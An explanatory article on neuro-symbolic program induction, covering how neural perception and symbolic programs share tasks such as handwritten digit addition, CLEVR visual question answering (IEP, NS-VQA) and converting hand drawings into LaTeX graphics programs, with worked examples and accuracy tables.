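# Neuro-symbolic program induction: dividing a problem between neural and symbolic components

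## What does it mean to split a problem between neural and symbolic parts?

Neuro-symbolic program induction is an approach to machine learning in which a neural network and an explicit computer program share the work of solving a problem. The network turns raw input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a pen drawing, into symbols, and the program computes an answer from them. Researchers have built systems of this kind to answer questions about pictures and to turn hand drawings into code. The split is useful because some tasks are easier to learn from examples and others are easier to program. Nobody can write down rules that recognise every handwritten 7, but a network trained on examples does this well. One line of code can state addition exactly, whereas a network may need thousands of examples to get it roughly right.

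### Programs, DSLs and executors

A program is a sequence of instructions that turns an input into an output. Each instruction has a fixed meaning, so a person who knows the language can follow the steps by hand. General languages such as Python can express nearly any computation, while a domain-specific language (DSL) has only a handful of operations that its designer chose for one kind of task. An executor is software that runs a program on given data and returns the result.

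The standard example is FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types the wanted result for a few rows, and the software derives a small program from them and applies it to the rest. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes it as the field's first commercial application. *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016) uses a domain-specific language based on FlashFill's. One of its tasks turns "Michael Johnson" into "Johnson, M." and "Martha D. Saunders" into "Saunders, M.". The language has little beyond operations for joining strings, inserting fixed text and extracting the part of the input between two positions, but these are enough for this task. The program joins whatever follows the last space, a comma and a space, the first character and a full stop.

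Program induction means finding such a program from examples of what it should do, instead of writing it by hand. Given pairs (i₁, o₁), …, (iₙ, oₙ), the task is to find a program P in the DSL with P(iⱼ) = oⱼ for every j. A few examples rarely rule out every wrong program. A program that copies characters 9 to 15 also gets "Johnson" out of "Michael Johnson", but it gets "ogers" out of "Barack Rogers". More examples and a well-chosen DSL both reduce the number of candidates, though even a small language contains an enormous number of programs.

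### The split, and a task that shows it

FlashFill starts from text, which already consists of symbols. A photograph does not. When the input x is raw, a split system first applies a neural component g, a trained network that maps x to symbols or to probabilities over symbols. A symbolic component h, which is explicit code, then computes with them:

y = h(g(x))

The discrete facts that pass from g to h, for instance a list of objects and their colours, are the intermediate symbols.

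The usual small example is adding two handwritten digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) used it to test DeepProbLog, a programming language in which logical rules can call neural networks. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network g takes one image at a time and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. The program h is a single rule that adds the two digits. For images of a 3 and a 5, the intermediate symbols are 3 and 5 and the answer is 8. The training data contain the two images and the number 8, but no label for either image. Training on final answers alone, without labels for the intermediate symbols or the program, is called weak supervision.

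A single network could also classify each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums, but it would have to handle 100 combinations of digits. In the split version, g only has to distinguish ten digits, because a person has already written the addition step.

Other tasks can be divided in the same way. Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, identified plant species from photographs of leaves. The network predicts a leaf's shape, margin and texture, and a decision tree written in Python picks the species. In another of their tasks, the network reads handwritten digits and operators, and a few lines of Python evaluate the formula. They also tried replacing the decision tree with a call to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. This version still fits the equation, but GPT-4 isn't symbolic in the usual sense, because nobody can read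 it step by step.

Neural and symbolic components fail in different ways. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) defines a symbolic function as always returning the correct result for the symbols it receives, and a network as only approximating an ideal labeller. Every program therefore has two meanings, one with the actual network and one with perfect labels. In digit sums, exact addition can't correct a misread digit, so accuracy falls as the number of digits grows. For a network that reads 99% of digits correctly, Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2025), in *CTSketch*, use 0.99ⁿ as a reference accuracy for sums of n digits, which gives 98% for two digits and 53% for 64. The true figure is slightly higher because misreadings can cancel, as when a 3 and a 5 are both read as 4 and the sum is still 8.

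In digit addition, a person supplies h, so there is no program to induce and only g is learned. In harder tasks, h must be found too. In visual question answering, a network translates each question into its own small program, and in sketch-to-code, a search finds a program that reproduces the drawing.

### Three ways to combine networks and programs

Splitting the problem is only one way to bring neural networks into program learning. Manhaeve and colleagues distinguish three.

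In an approach called neural execution, networks capture a program's behaviour. In one such system, a programmer writes part of a program in the language Forth and leaves holes, which are filled by networks trained on input-output examples. In a sorting program, for example, a network might determine at each step whether to swap two numbers.

In neurally guided search, a symbolic algorithm searches systematically for a program, and a neural network scores the possible branches to determine which one to try next. The result is ordinary code.

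Neural program construction divides a problem into parts, gives each part to a neural or a symbolic component, and then synchronises the components. From here on, "split" means this whole process. Visual question answering and sketch-to-code are examples. To synchronise the components, the neural component g must output symbols that the symbolic component h has operations for, and training must lead g to use those symbols with the meanings that h's operations rely on. Neural Logic Machines, by contrast, learn well but express the whole program through a network.

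Splitting a problem can overlap with guided search. For example, a visual question answering system whose network writes a program does something close to guided search when it handles the question. A better test for a split is whether a network sits between the raw input and the running program when the system answers.

By that test, the "neuro-symbolic program synthesis" of Parisotto and colleagues is guided search, despite the name. Their input is text, so the system needs no perception. Their network starts from an empty program and expands it piece by piece, using the examples to assign a probability to every DSL rule that could apply next. They describe this both as avoiding an explicit search and as a neural encoding of one. The network has no further role once the program is complete, whereas in a split system the neural and symbolic parts both help produce the answer. The system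 found a correct program for 63% of string tasks not seen in training, and for 94% when it could sample 100 candidate programs. On 238 real FlashFill tasks, it found one for 38%.

The terms "induction" and "synthesis" are also used inconsistently. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, define synthesis as automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as some specification. Examples are one kind of specification, so under this definition induction is a special case of synthesis. But *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) notes that program induction "suffers from competing definitions". In one, synthesis deduces a program from a complete specification, while induction generalises from a partial one. In the other, synthesis returns a program, while induction only mimics a program's behaviour. Parisotto and colleagues, *Leveraging Grammar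 and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) and *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) all use the second definition.

By 2024 the meaning of "induction" had nearly reversed. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a contest in abstract grid puzzles, uses it to mean finding an explicit program, and contrasts it with "transduction", predicting the output directly. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same architecture to solve the same puzzles in each way. The inductive models did better at precise computation and at combining several concepts, while the transductive ones did better at fuzzier, perceptual concepts. This gives some support for dividing the labour, although both kinds of model are neural networks and neither takes photographs as input.

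Program induction in the broad sense, finding a program from examples, fits systems that split the problem between neural and symbolic parts. In this sense, training a network to behave like a program without producing readable code is purely neural program induction.

### Learning through a program that has no gradient

Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. That direction comes from derivatives passed back from the error to the weights through every component in between. A discrete program among those components stops this from working. Suppose g gives an image a probability of 0.60 of being a 1 and 0.40 of being a 7, and the system passes the likelier digit to h. If a small change to a weight raises 0.60 to 0.61, the digit is still a 1, so the sum and the error don't change. The slope is zero almost everywhere,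 and at the point where 7 becomes likelier than 1, the sum jumps by six.

REINFORCE is an old way round this, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Instead of taking the likeliest symbol, the system draws one at random according to g's probabilities, runs h, and receives a reward r, for instance 1 for the right sum and 0 for a wrong one. Training then raises the expected reward, which does change smoothly as the probabilities change. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is

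∇E[r] = E[(r − b) · ∇ log p(z | x, θ)]

Here z stands for the drawn symbols, p(z | x, θ) is the probability the network gave them, and b is a baseline, any number that does not depend on the draw. The formula uses the identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p to turn a sum over every possible z into an average that a few random draws can estimate. The program affects only r, so the program does not need to be differentiable.

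Take the same image again, and suppose the other image is certainly a 4 and the label is 5. For a choice between two outcomes, Williams gives the update Δp = ρ · r · (s − p). In this case p is the probability of reading a 1, s is 1 if the draw was a 1 and 0 if it was a 7, and ρ sets the step size. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1:

- Draw 1: 4 + 1 = 5, so r = 1 and Δp = 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.04.
- Draw 7: 4 + 7 = 11, so r = 0 and Δp = 0.1 × 0 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.

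The average step is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.024, towards the correct reading. Williams proved more generally that, for any rule of this form, the average update points in a direction that raises expected reward, unless the gradient is already zero.

Individual samples are very noisy, though. An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly over the ten digits. If the label is 8, only nine of the 100 possible pairs add up to it, so about 91 draws in 100 get no reward. Eight of those nine pairs are rewarded even though they are wrong, such as 4 + 4 when the true digits are 3 and 5. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that this signal gets weaker as the program takes more inputs.

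De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2023) explain in *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* that REINFORCE's gradient estimates are right on average but vary widely between samples, whereas methods that replace discrete sampling with a smooth approximation have a systematic error. Their own estimator, IndeCateR, takes each symbol in turn, tries all its values and samples the other symbols. It provably varies less than REINFORCE but needs more program runs. With three symbols of three values each, it needs nine runs instead of one. Choi and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 93% on sums of four digits to 0.5% on sums of 256, where the 0.99ⁿ yardstick is still about 8%. Other methods avoid sampling by running the program on probabilities, or by working back from the known answer to symbols that would explain it.

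### What the split should gain

Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* sets out four goals for learning functions as programs: generalisation from less data, reuse of parts, readability and safety checking. The survey covers more than systems split into neural and symbolic parts, and many of its examples come from robot-style control or classifying animal behaviour. For split systems of the form y = h(g(x)), the four goals are best treated as claims to test.

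The argument about data is that a DSL rules out most wrong functions before learning starts, and that a loop works on input of any length by construction. Chaudhuri says only that such models may generalise better. A fair comparison would train the split system and a single network on the same labels, then test both on longer inputs or new combinations.

DreamCoder, which writes programs and saves the fragments they share for reuse, built a small library of vector algebra while fitting physics equations. In a split system, the reusable part is g. A digit reader that learned from sums should work unchanged with a different program, and freezing g while replacing h would test this.

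A readable program can be less accurate than a neural network. Chaudhuri shows a short program that detects when one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. It reports a sniff if the two mice are close or if their accelerations differ little. The program scored 0.87 and a recurrent neural network scored 0.89, a small difference. But the program's input was already a table of distances and accelerations. If the input were raw video, a network would have to process it first, and a person could read the program h but would have to trust the network.

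Checking has the same limitation. One technique in the survey replaces the neural part with an arbitrary choice and proves that the program is safe whatever the network outputs. Applied to digit addition, this would prove that the answer lies between 0 and 18, but not that the network recognized the digits correctly.

Someone also has to design the DSL in advance. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) identifies having to do this by hand for every new domain as the main obstacle to scaling the classical methods. Chaudhuri adds that an unnecessarily restrictive language can make learning worse, and that searching for entirely new program structures remains a hard open problem.

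## How does such a system answer a question about a picture?

The work of designing a DSL by hand is easiest to judge on a task where someone has already done it. One such task is visual question answering, in which a system answers an ordinary-language question about a picture. The questions in CLEVR, the standard test of reasoning for this task, all began as programs in a small language, and researchers have built several systems that turn the questions back into programs.

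### CLEVR, a test made from programs

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) made the *CLEVR* dataset because networks were scoring well on earlier tests for the wrong reasons. Collections of photographs have regularities that let a network answer questions without using the picture. For instance, people mostly ask what covers the ground when there is snow on it, so "snow" is a good guess. The dataset's name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching it.

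The pictures are computer renderings of three to ten simple solids. Each object has a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (large or small), a material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible combinations. The generator picks objects at random, places them so that all are at least partly visible, and renders the scene. It also saves a list of the objects with their attributes and positions, which contains all the information needed to answer the questions.

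The questions come from 90 families, each with one program template and about four sentence templates. For example, "How many red things are there?" goes with the program `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`, which takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. To make a question, the generator fills in a program template, runs the program on the saved list to get the answer, and fills in a matching sentence template. It throws out questions with an ambiguous reference, such as "the cube to the right of the sphere" when there are two such cubes. It also evens out the answers within each family, so that a system gains little by guessing from the wording. The finished dataset has 100,000 images and about a million questions, 853,554 of them distinct.

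The networks of 2016 did badly on CLEVR. On yes-or-no questions about whether two objects share an attribute, every model that the CLEVR team tried scored about 50%, which is chance level. But the team warned that accuracy on CLEVR is not a goal in itself, because a hand-crafted system built with knowledge of the CLEVR world could do well there and fail on real pictures. This warning applies to the systems described below, since those that do best on CLEVR have the most knowledge of how it works.

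### Programs whose steps are networks

Neural module networks are slightly older than CLEVR. The system of Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, assembles a new network for every question from a stock of small ones, called modules. Most modules pass each other heat maps over the image, which are high in the regions that matter and low elsewhere. Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?":

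- `attend[red]` and `attend[circle]` each produce a heat map from the image, one for red things and one for circles.
- `re-attend[above]` shifts the circle map upwards, so that it is high in the area above each circle.
- `combine[and]` keeps the places where the shifted map and the red map are both high.
- `measure[is]` turns the remaining heat into "yes" or "no".

A fifth type, `classify`, handles questions such as "what colour is the truck?" by choosing a label for the region highlighted in the heat map.

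The plan of the computation is readable, but the names of the modules are only labels. Each module learns its function in training. For example, `attend[red]` starts as an untrained network. It learns to find red things because it is used in every question about something red, and because training on the answers favours weights that mark the red regions.

On a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about images of coloured shapes, the system reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. On photographs it scored 55.1%, only slightly above the 54.1% of an earlier network. One weakness was the plan, which came from an off-the-shelf grammar parser and some fixed rules. The parser turned "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)`, and it failed on CLEVR's long questions.

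Two groups replaced the parser in 2017. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (*Learning to Reason*, 2017) trained a recurrent network to output the layout of modules directly. The network first imitated expert layouts, then improved on them with a REINFORCE-style rule.

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the system usually called IEP. Its program generator, a recurrent network, reads the question and outputs a program in CLEVR's own language. Its execution engine then runs the program on the image, using one small network for each function in the language. Each network takes one or two arrays of 128 × 14 × 14 numbers and returns one of the same size, so any function can feed any other. A classifier picks an answer from the last array. Even `count` is a network that returns such an array, so the system has no explicit count until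 the classifier picks a number as the answer.

CLEVR includes the true program for each question, so the generator and the engine can learn separately from known programs. With all 700,000 programs, IEP scored 96.9%. In real use nobody would have so many, and training both parts together from answers alone is hard. The engine needs correct programs to learn what each function should do, but the generator has to find those programs without being shown any. As a compromise, Johnson and colleagues trained the generator on a small number of true programs, froze it while the engine learned from its output, and then adjusted both with REINFORCE. This gave 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000.

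IEP therefore only partly divides the problem between neural and symbolic components. Its program is explicit, but each step passes on its result as an array of 25,088 numbers, which has no meaning that a person can look up.

### NS-VQA: a table instead of an array

In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) kept the program generator but replaced the neural engine with a symbolic executor written in ordinary Python. Their system, NS-VQA, has one neural component that turns the picture into a table of objects and another that turns the question into a program. The executor then runs the program on the table.

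Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, first finds each object in the picture, marks which pixels belong to it, and gives it a class. There are 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour, and the system drops any detection that scores below 0.9. ResNet-34, a standard image network, then takes each object's segment together with the whole picture and estimates the object's position in three dimensions. It needs the whole picture because a close crop of a sphere doesn't show where the sphere stands. The output is a table with one row per object, listing its size, shape, material, colour and coordinates.

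The question goes through a sequence-to-sequence network, the type then common in machine translation, which here translates English into a program. An encoder reads the question in both directions and produces one vector eᵢ for each word. A decoder then outputs the program one operation at a time. At step t it has an internal state qₜ, and it computes

αₜᵢ ∝ exp(qₜ · eᵢ),  cₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ eᵢ,  yₜ ~ softmax(W[qₜ, cₜ])

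The weights αₜᵢ measure how relevant each word is to the current step, and cₜ is the weighted average of the word vectors. The last expression uses qₜ, cₜ and a learned matrix W to compute a probability for every possible next operation yₜ. When the decoder is about to output a colour filter, for example, most of the weight can fall on the word "red".

The executor has one Python function for each operation in the program. Yi and colleagues call these functions modules too, but each is a few lines of fixed code with no learned parameters. Each has declared input and output types. The types are *scene* (a list of objects), *object* (one row of the table), *entry* (an attribute value such as "metal"), number, and Boolean (yes or no).

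### A worked question

Suppose the two vision networks have produced this table from an invented picture. For simplicity, the table shows only the x coordinate, and a smaller x means further left.

| ID | Size | Shape | Material | Colour | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | cube | metal | green | −2.1 |
| 2 | small | sphere | rubber | red | 0.4 |
| 3 | large | sphere | rubber | green | 1.8 |
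| 4 | small | cube | metal | red | −1.3 |

A correct program for the question "Does the large thing to the left of the red sphere have the same material as the small cube?" has 14 operations.

| Step | Operation | Output | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | [1, 2, 3, 4] | scene |
| 2 | `filter_color[red]` | [2, 4] | scene |
| 3 | `filter_shape[sphere]` | [2] | scene |
| 4 | `unique` | 2 | object |
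| 5 | `relate_left` | [1, 4] | scene |
| 6 | `filter_size[large]` | [1] | scene |
| 7 | `unique` | 1 | object |
| 8 | `query_material` | metal | entry |
| 9 | `scene` | [1, 2, 3, 4] | scene |
| 10 | `filter_size[small]` | [2, 4] | scene |
| 11 | `filter_shape[cube]` | [4] | scene |
| 12 | `unique` | 4 | object |
| 13 | `query_material` | metal | entry |
| 14 | `equal_material` | yes | Boolean |

Steps 1 to 8 find the large thing and look up its material. The second `scene`, at step 9, goes back to the full list and starts a separate branch for the small cube. The final operation takes the results of both branches. Without "left of the red sphere", there would be two large things to choose from, and choosing object 3 would have given the answer "no".

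The operation `unique` takes the single object out of the list [2], because `relate_left` needs an object to measure from, not a list. If the question parser had left out step 4, `relate_left` would get a scene instead of an object, and the executor would raise an error flag. NS-VQA then picks an answer at random from the possible outputs of the last operation. For `equal_material` these are "yes" and "no", so a broken program is still right half the time. If the last operation were `query_color`, it would be right one time in eight. Guessing is reasonable on a benchmark where every question needs an answer, but someone relying on the system would be better off seeing the error.

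### When the table is wrong

The executor can detect a type mismatch, but it can't detect a vision error because it has nothing to check the table against. If the vision networks misread object 4 as rubber, all 14 operations run normally and the answer is "no".

Some misreadings do cause a detectable failure. If the networks classify the red sphere as brown, step 3 returns an empty list and `unique` has nothing to return. Eiter, Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering*, use this kind of failure to correct misreadings. NS-VQA produces a single table, but their system keeps every reading of an object whose score passes a threshold. A logic solver then looks for the most probable combination of readings under which the question has an answer. In their example, the scene has one red cylinder that the network rates as more likely blue, and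 the question is "What shape is the red object?" If the cylinder is blue, there is no red object to describe, so the solver chooses red and returns "cylinder". This works only when the wrong reading would leave the question without an answer. It would not correct a misread material in the question above, because "yes" and "no" are both consistent answers.

Errors in the table can lead to wrong answers even when the program is correct. In *WINE*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) answered 1,024 CLEVR questions using the correct programs and object positions. A small general-purpose vision-language model, with extra classifiers trained on attribute labels, read the objects' attributes. Accuracy was about 91% when it read every attribute. NS-VQA, which also has to work out the programs and positions, does much better with vision networks trained on CLEVR-style pictures.

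A program often doesn't need the whole table, so the system runs it on sets of possible values and stops as soon as every remaining possibility gives the same answer. For example, if a question about material could refer to either of two objects and both are metal, the answer is "metal" whichever object is meant.

### What the training needs

NS-VQA needs three kinds of training data, and only one of them is cheap to describe as "answers".

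CLEVR doesn't supply the outlines of its objects, so Yi and colleagues trained the vision networks on 4,000 new images rendered with CLEVR's own generator. Each image contained three to ten objects, and the team recorded every object's outline, shape, size, colour, material and coordinates. They trained the detector first, then ran it on the same images, matched each detected segment to a labelled object, and trained the second network on those pairs.

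The question parser first learned from 270 questions paired with their correct programs, three from each of CLEVR's 90 question families. In this supervised training, the network learned to predict each operation of the known program.

The next stage used REINFORCE on questions that have answers but no programs. Each random sample is a whole program, and the reward depends only on whether its answer is correct. This stage could run for up to two million steps of 64 questions each. According to *Neural-Symbolic Visual Question Answering (NS-VQA)*, the guide to the code, the released version used all of the about 700,000 question-answer pairs in CLEVR's training set.

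NS-VQA needs the 270 programs because REINFORCE can only reinforce programs that the parser samples. An untrained parser that picks operations at random has practically no chance of producing a working sequence of 14. After pretraining, a fair share of its samples are right or nearly right, so REINFORCE has rewarded programs to learn from. The executor's operations are also fixed, so a correct program earns its reward whenever the table is right. In IEP, a correct program can fail because the engine hasn't yet learned what `filter_color[red]` should do. The fixed operations are probably the main reason NS-VQA needs so few programs.

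The fixed executor limits how the vision networks can be trained, though. Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the executor in a relative of NS-VQA, which answers questions about videos, has no gradient, so the vision network has to learn from labelled data. In NS-VQA too, the rewards train only the question parser, and the vision networks learn nothing from a wrong answer. Later systems made the executor differentiable so that perception could learn from answers without object labels.

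### Accuracy, data and storage

The scores below are overall accuracy on CLEVR. "Programs" counts the true programs that each system saw in training.

| System | Programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | none | 92.6% |
| Best standard network in the IEP comparison | none | 73.2% |
| Learned layouts of modules (Hu and colleagues) | 700,000 | 83.7% |
| IEP | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| IEP | 18,000 | 95.4% |
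| IEP | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| MAC, an attention-based neural network | none | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA | 90 | 74.4% |
| NS-VQA | 180 | 89.5% |
| NS-VQA | 270 | 99.8% |

NS-VQA's accuracy depends heavily on how many programs it is pretrained on. With 90 programs, one per question family, it scored 53.7% on questions that compare two numbers, which is barely better than chance. With 270 it scored 99.9%. NS-VQA's figures are averages of three runs, which differed by less than 0.1 points with 270 programs and by more with fewer.

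Comparing NS-VQA's 270 programs with IEP's 700,000 somewhat overstates how much less labelling NS-VQA needs, because it replaces most of the program labels with object labels. IEP used no labelled objects. It took its image features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and learned the rest from programs and answers. On CLEVR, the generator that makes the pictures and questions also produces both kinds of label. For real photographs, someone would have to outline thousands of objects, which may well take more work than writing programs for a few thousand questions.

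MAC is neural from end to end and trained without programs, yet it reached 98.9% on CLEVR, so a high score did not require a split between neural and symbolic components, even in 2018. NS-VQA cut the errors from about one question in 90 to one in 500, and it needed fewer training questions. In slides for their conference talk, Yi and colleagues reported 91% accuracy when the system trained on 1% of the questions and 99.7% when it trained on 10%, both well ahead of the other systems they compared. These percentages don't include the labelled images that NS-VQA also needed for training.

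The human score on CLEVR is a weak standard for comparison. It is the accuracy of the majority vote of three online workers on each of 5,500 questions, and they did worst, at 79.0%, when judging whether two groups have the same number of objects. The answer key comes from exact coordinates and a strict definition of words like "left" and "behind". Johnson and colleagues noticed that people use these words differently, so some of the human "errors" may be disagreements about what the words mean.

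The table also takes up little space. To answer later questions about a picture, NS-VQA needs to store less than 100 bytes per image in a compact encoding, while IEP and similar systems must keep the image or its feature arrays, which take up at least 20,000 bytes. The released NS-VQA code saves its tables for the 15,000 validation images as a 15.2-megabyte text file, or about 1,000 bytes per image, which is still twenty times smaller. The table is small because it leaves out everything that has no column, so a question about an object's shadow would need the original picture and a new column.

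### Moving to a new domain

To see whether the design works outside CLEVR, Yi and colleagues applied it to scenes from the video game Minecraft. They rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to six objects drawn from 12 kinds, such as pigs, wolves and trees. They used 9,000 scenes, with 88,109 questions, for training and the other 1,000 for testing.

The training procedure stayed the same, but nearly everything it was applied to had to change. The table got new columns for the kind of object, its position on the ground, and the direction it faces. The language got new operations, such as `filter_animal`, `filter_closest`, `relate_farther` and `query_direction`. Some of these encode knowledge about the game, such as that wolves and pigs are animals, and that animals and trees are "creatures". The team also had to generate new questions with their programs and retrain the vision networks and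 the parser.

Accuracy was 71.1% with 50 programs, 72.4% with 100, 86.9% with 200 and 87.3% with 500. It rose little from 200 to 500, so more programs would probably not have helped much. The parser kept producing good programs, and the team traced most of the remaining mistakes to objects largely hidden behind others. They gave no score for any other system on these scenes, so it isn't clear how hard the questions are. The Minecraft pictures are also renderings, each with a known list of objects behind it.

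In a small test on real objects, the CLEVR vision networks ran without further training on photographs of CLEVR-like shapes made from paper boxes and rolls. They got most of the objects right but sometimes mistook shadows for objects.

Ordinary photographs are harder. In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) point out that the operations in NS-VQA follow the language of one dataset, and they replace them with general first-order logic. They also tested a symbolic system on GQA, a dataset of generated questions about real photographs. Given the correct list of objects and relations for each photograph, the system answered 96% of the questions correctly. For GQA at least, tables and programs are nearly sufficient, and the hard part is getting the table from the photograph.

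The other task, writing the operations, has since become easier. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), an object detector still turns CLEVR pictures into lists of facts and a logic program computes the answers, but a language model helps supply the rules.

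## How does such a system turn a hand drawing into code?

A system that turns drawings into code can run its program and compare the resulting picture with the original, a check that NS-VQA lacks. But its task is harder in one way, because it must choose among the huge number of programs that fit a drawing of sixteen boxes, whereas a question about a picture more or less gives the steps of the program needed to answer it.

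*Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images* (Ellis, Ritchie and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a system that turns simple drawings into programs in a subset of LaTeX, the typesetting language common in mathematics and computer science. The drawings contain circles, boxes and arrows, often in repeating patterns, and resemble the figures in machine-learning papers.

Ellis and colleagues assume that a program issues drawing commands, which make the picture. Their system works backwards, using a neural component to recover the list of commands from the pixels and a symbolic search to find a program that issues them. This list, which they call a spec, is the intermediate symbolic representation, like the table in NS-VQA.

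### From pixels to a list of commands

The list can contain only three kinds of command: `circle(x, y)`, `rectangle(x1, y1, x2, y2)` and `line(x1, y1, x2, y2, arrow, dashed)`, where `arrow` and `dashed` are each true or false. All coordinates are whole numbers on a 16 × 16 grid.

The network builds the list one command at a time. At each step it takes in two images, the target drawing and a rendering of the commands so far, so that the difference between them is what remains to be drawn. It predicts the type of the next command and then its coordinates one by one, and an attention mechanism shifts to the relevant part of the image for each number. A STOP output ends the list. The probability of a whole list S for an image I is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

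P(S | I) = P(S₁ | I) · P(S₂ | I, S₁) · … · P(STOP | I, S)

Ellis and colleagues generated 100,000 random scenes as training data, so each image came with its correct list. Training took about a day on one graphics card.

A network like this can't take back a mistake. If the third command is wrong, every later step starts from a wrong picture. Ellis and colleagues therefore added Sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that carries many partial answers forward at once:

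1. Start with a large set of blank pages.
2. On each page, add one command, drawn at random according to the network's probabilities.
3. Render every page and compare it with the target.
4. Copy the pages that fit well, drop the ones that fit badly, and return to step 2 until the lists are complete.

The system keeps lists in proportion to L(I | render(S)) × P(S | I), where L is high when the rendering is close to the target and P(S | I) is the network's probability for the list. Including the network's probability in this score is unusual, but it improved accuracy.

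The sampling helped most on scenes larger than those in training, which had at most 12 objects. With sampling, the network still parsed computer-rendered scenes with about twice as many objects almost perfectly. Neither the network nor the sampler alone could do this in the same running time, about one second per object. A network modeled on an image captioner, which reads the picture once and then writes out the whole list, also failed on crowded scenes.

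Ellis and colleagues made two changes to handle real pen drawings. They roughened the training images with a pencil-like style, small shifts, and random changes to brightness, position and size. They also replaced L, which had measured distance pixel by pixel and worked badly because a hand drawing never exactly matches a rendering. The new L is another network, which takes two images and estimates how many drawing commands differ between them.

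Ellis and colleagues tested the system on 100 drawings that people had made carefully by hand on graph paper. Its top reading matched the correct list exactly for 63 drawings, and the correct list was among its top five readings for 70. For four drawings, none of the readings overlapped with the correct list. The researchers suggested that a practical tool could show the user several readings to choose from.

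### The cheapest program that draws the list

A correct list is enough to redraw the picture, but sixteen separate `rectangle` commands don't express the fact that the boxes form a grid. The system's DSL can express such structure by combining the three drawing commands with a `for` loop, a `reflect` operation that mirrors part of the drawing, and an `if` that skips the first pass of a loop. The `if` is useful for connected grids, since three circles in a row need only two lines between them. Coordinates take the form a × i + b, where i is a loop counter.

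Many programs in this DSL draw the same list, and the system chooses the cheapest. The cost of a program is the sum of these charges:

- 1 for each drawing command, loop or reflection
- ⅓ for each distinct multiplier a after the first
- 1 extra for a loop that always runs exactly twice, which steers pairs towards `reflect`

One of the test drawings is a four-by-four grid of boxes. The solver's program for it has two nested loops. This version is equivalent but counts upwards:

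```
for i from 0 to 3:
    for j from 0 to 3:
        rectangle(3*i, 2*j, 3*i + 2, 2*j + 1)
```

The two loops and the rectangle cost 3. Using two multipliers, 3 and 2, adds ⅓, for a total of about 3.3. The plain list of 16 commands costs 16, and a single loop over the columns with four rectangles inside it costs about 5, so the nested version has the lowest cost. If the rows and columns had the same spacing, the program would need only one multiplier and would cost exactly 3, so the small penalty for multipliers favours regular spacing.

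In symbols, the system solves

program(S) = argmax over p of [p draws exactly S] · exp(−cost(p))

where the bracket is 1 if the program draws the list and 0 if not. This treats exp(−cost) as the probability of a program before anyone has seen the drawing. By that measure the nested loops are about 300,000 times as probable as the plain list. Both draw the same picture, so the preference for short explanations has to settle it.

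The search uses Sketch, a program-synthesis tool named after the partial programs that its users write. Sketch turns the search into a large set of logical constraints and passes them to a solver. With nesting limited to three levels, it is guaranteed to find the best-scoring program eventually. This took from minutes to hours, and for 27% of the drawings it had not finished after an hour.

### Learning where to search first

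To speed this up, Ellis and colleagues divided the search into 24 smaller ones. Each uses a different combination of four settings: whether to allow loops, whether to allow reflections, whether to solve the drawing piece by piece or all at once, and whether to limit the depth to one, two or three. A narrow search finishes quickly but may exclude the simplest program.

A learned search policy π divides the computer's time among the 24 searches, which run in parallel. If a search needs t seconds on its own and gets a share π of the time, it finishes after t/π seconds. For example, a ten-second search would finish after 20 seconds with half the time, but after 1,000 seconds with 1% of it. Training lowers t/π for the searches that contain a best-scoring program. The policy has 96 adjustable numbers, and its only input is the counts of circles, rectangles and lines in the list.

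The table shows how long each method took to find a cheapest program for the 100 drawings.

| Method | Median time | Not solved in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch alone | 274 s | 27% |
| Network that predicts which DSL operations are needed | 187 s | 2% |
| Learned search policy | 28 s | 2% |
| Perfect policy (not achievable) | 6 s | 2% |
| Network straight from image to program | 63 s | 94% |

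The perfect policy always picks the fastest search that contains a minimum-cost program, though nobody could know in advance which search that is. The learned policy solved 58% of the drawings within a minute.

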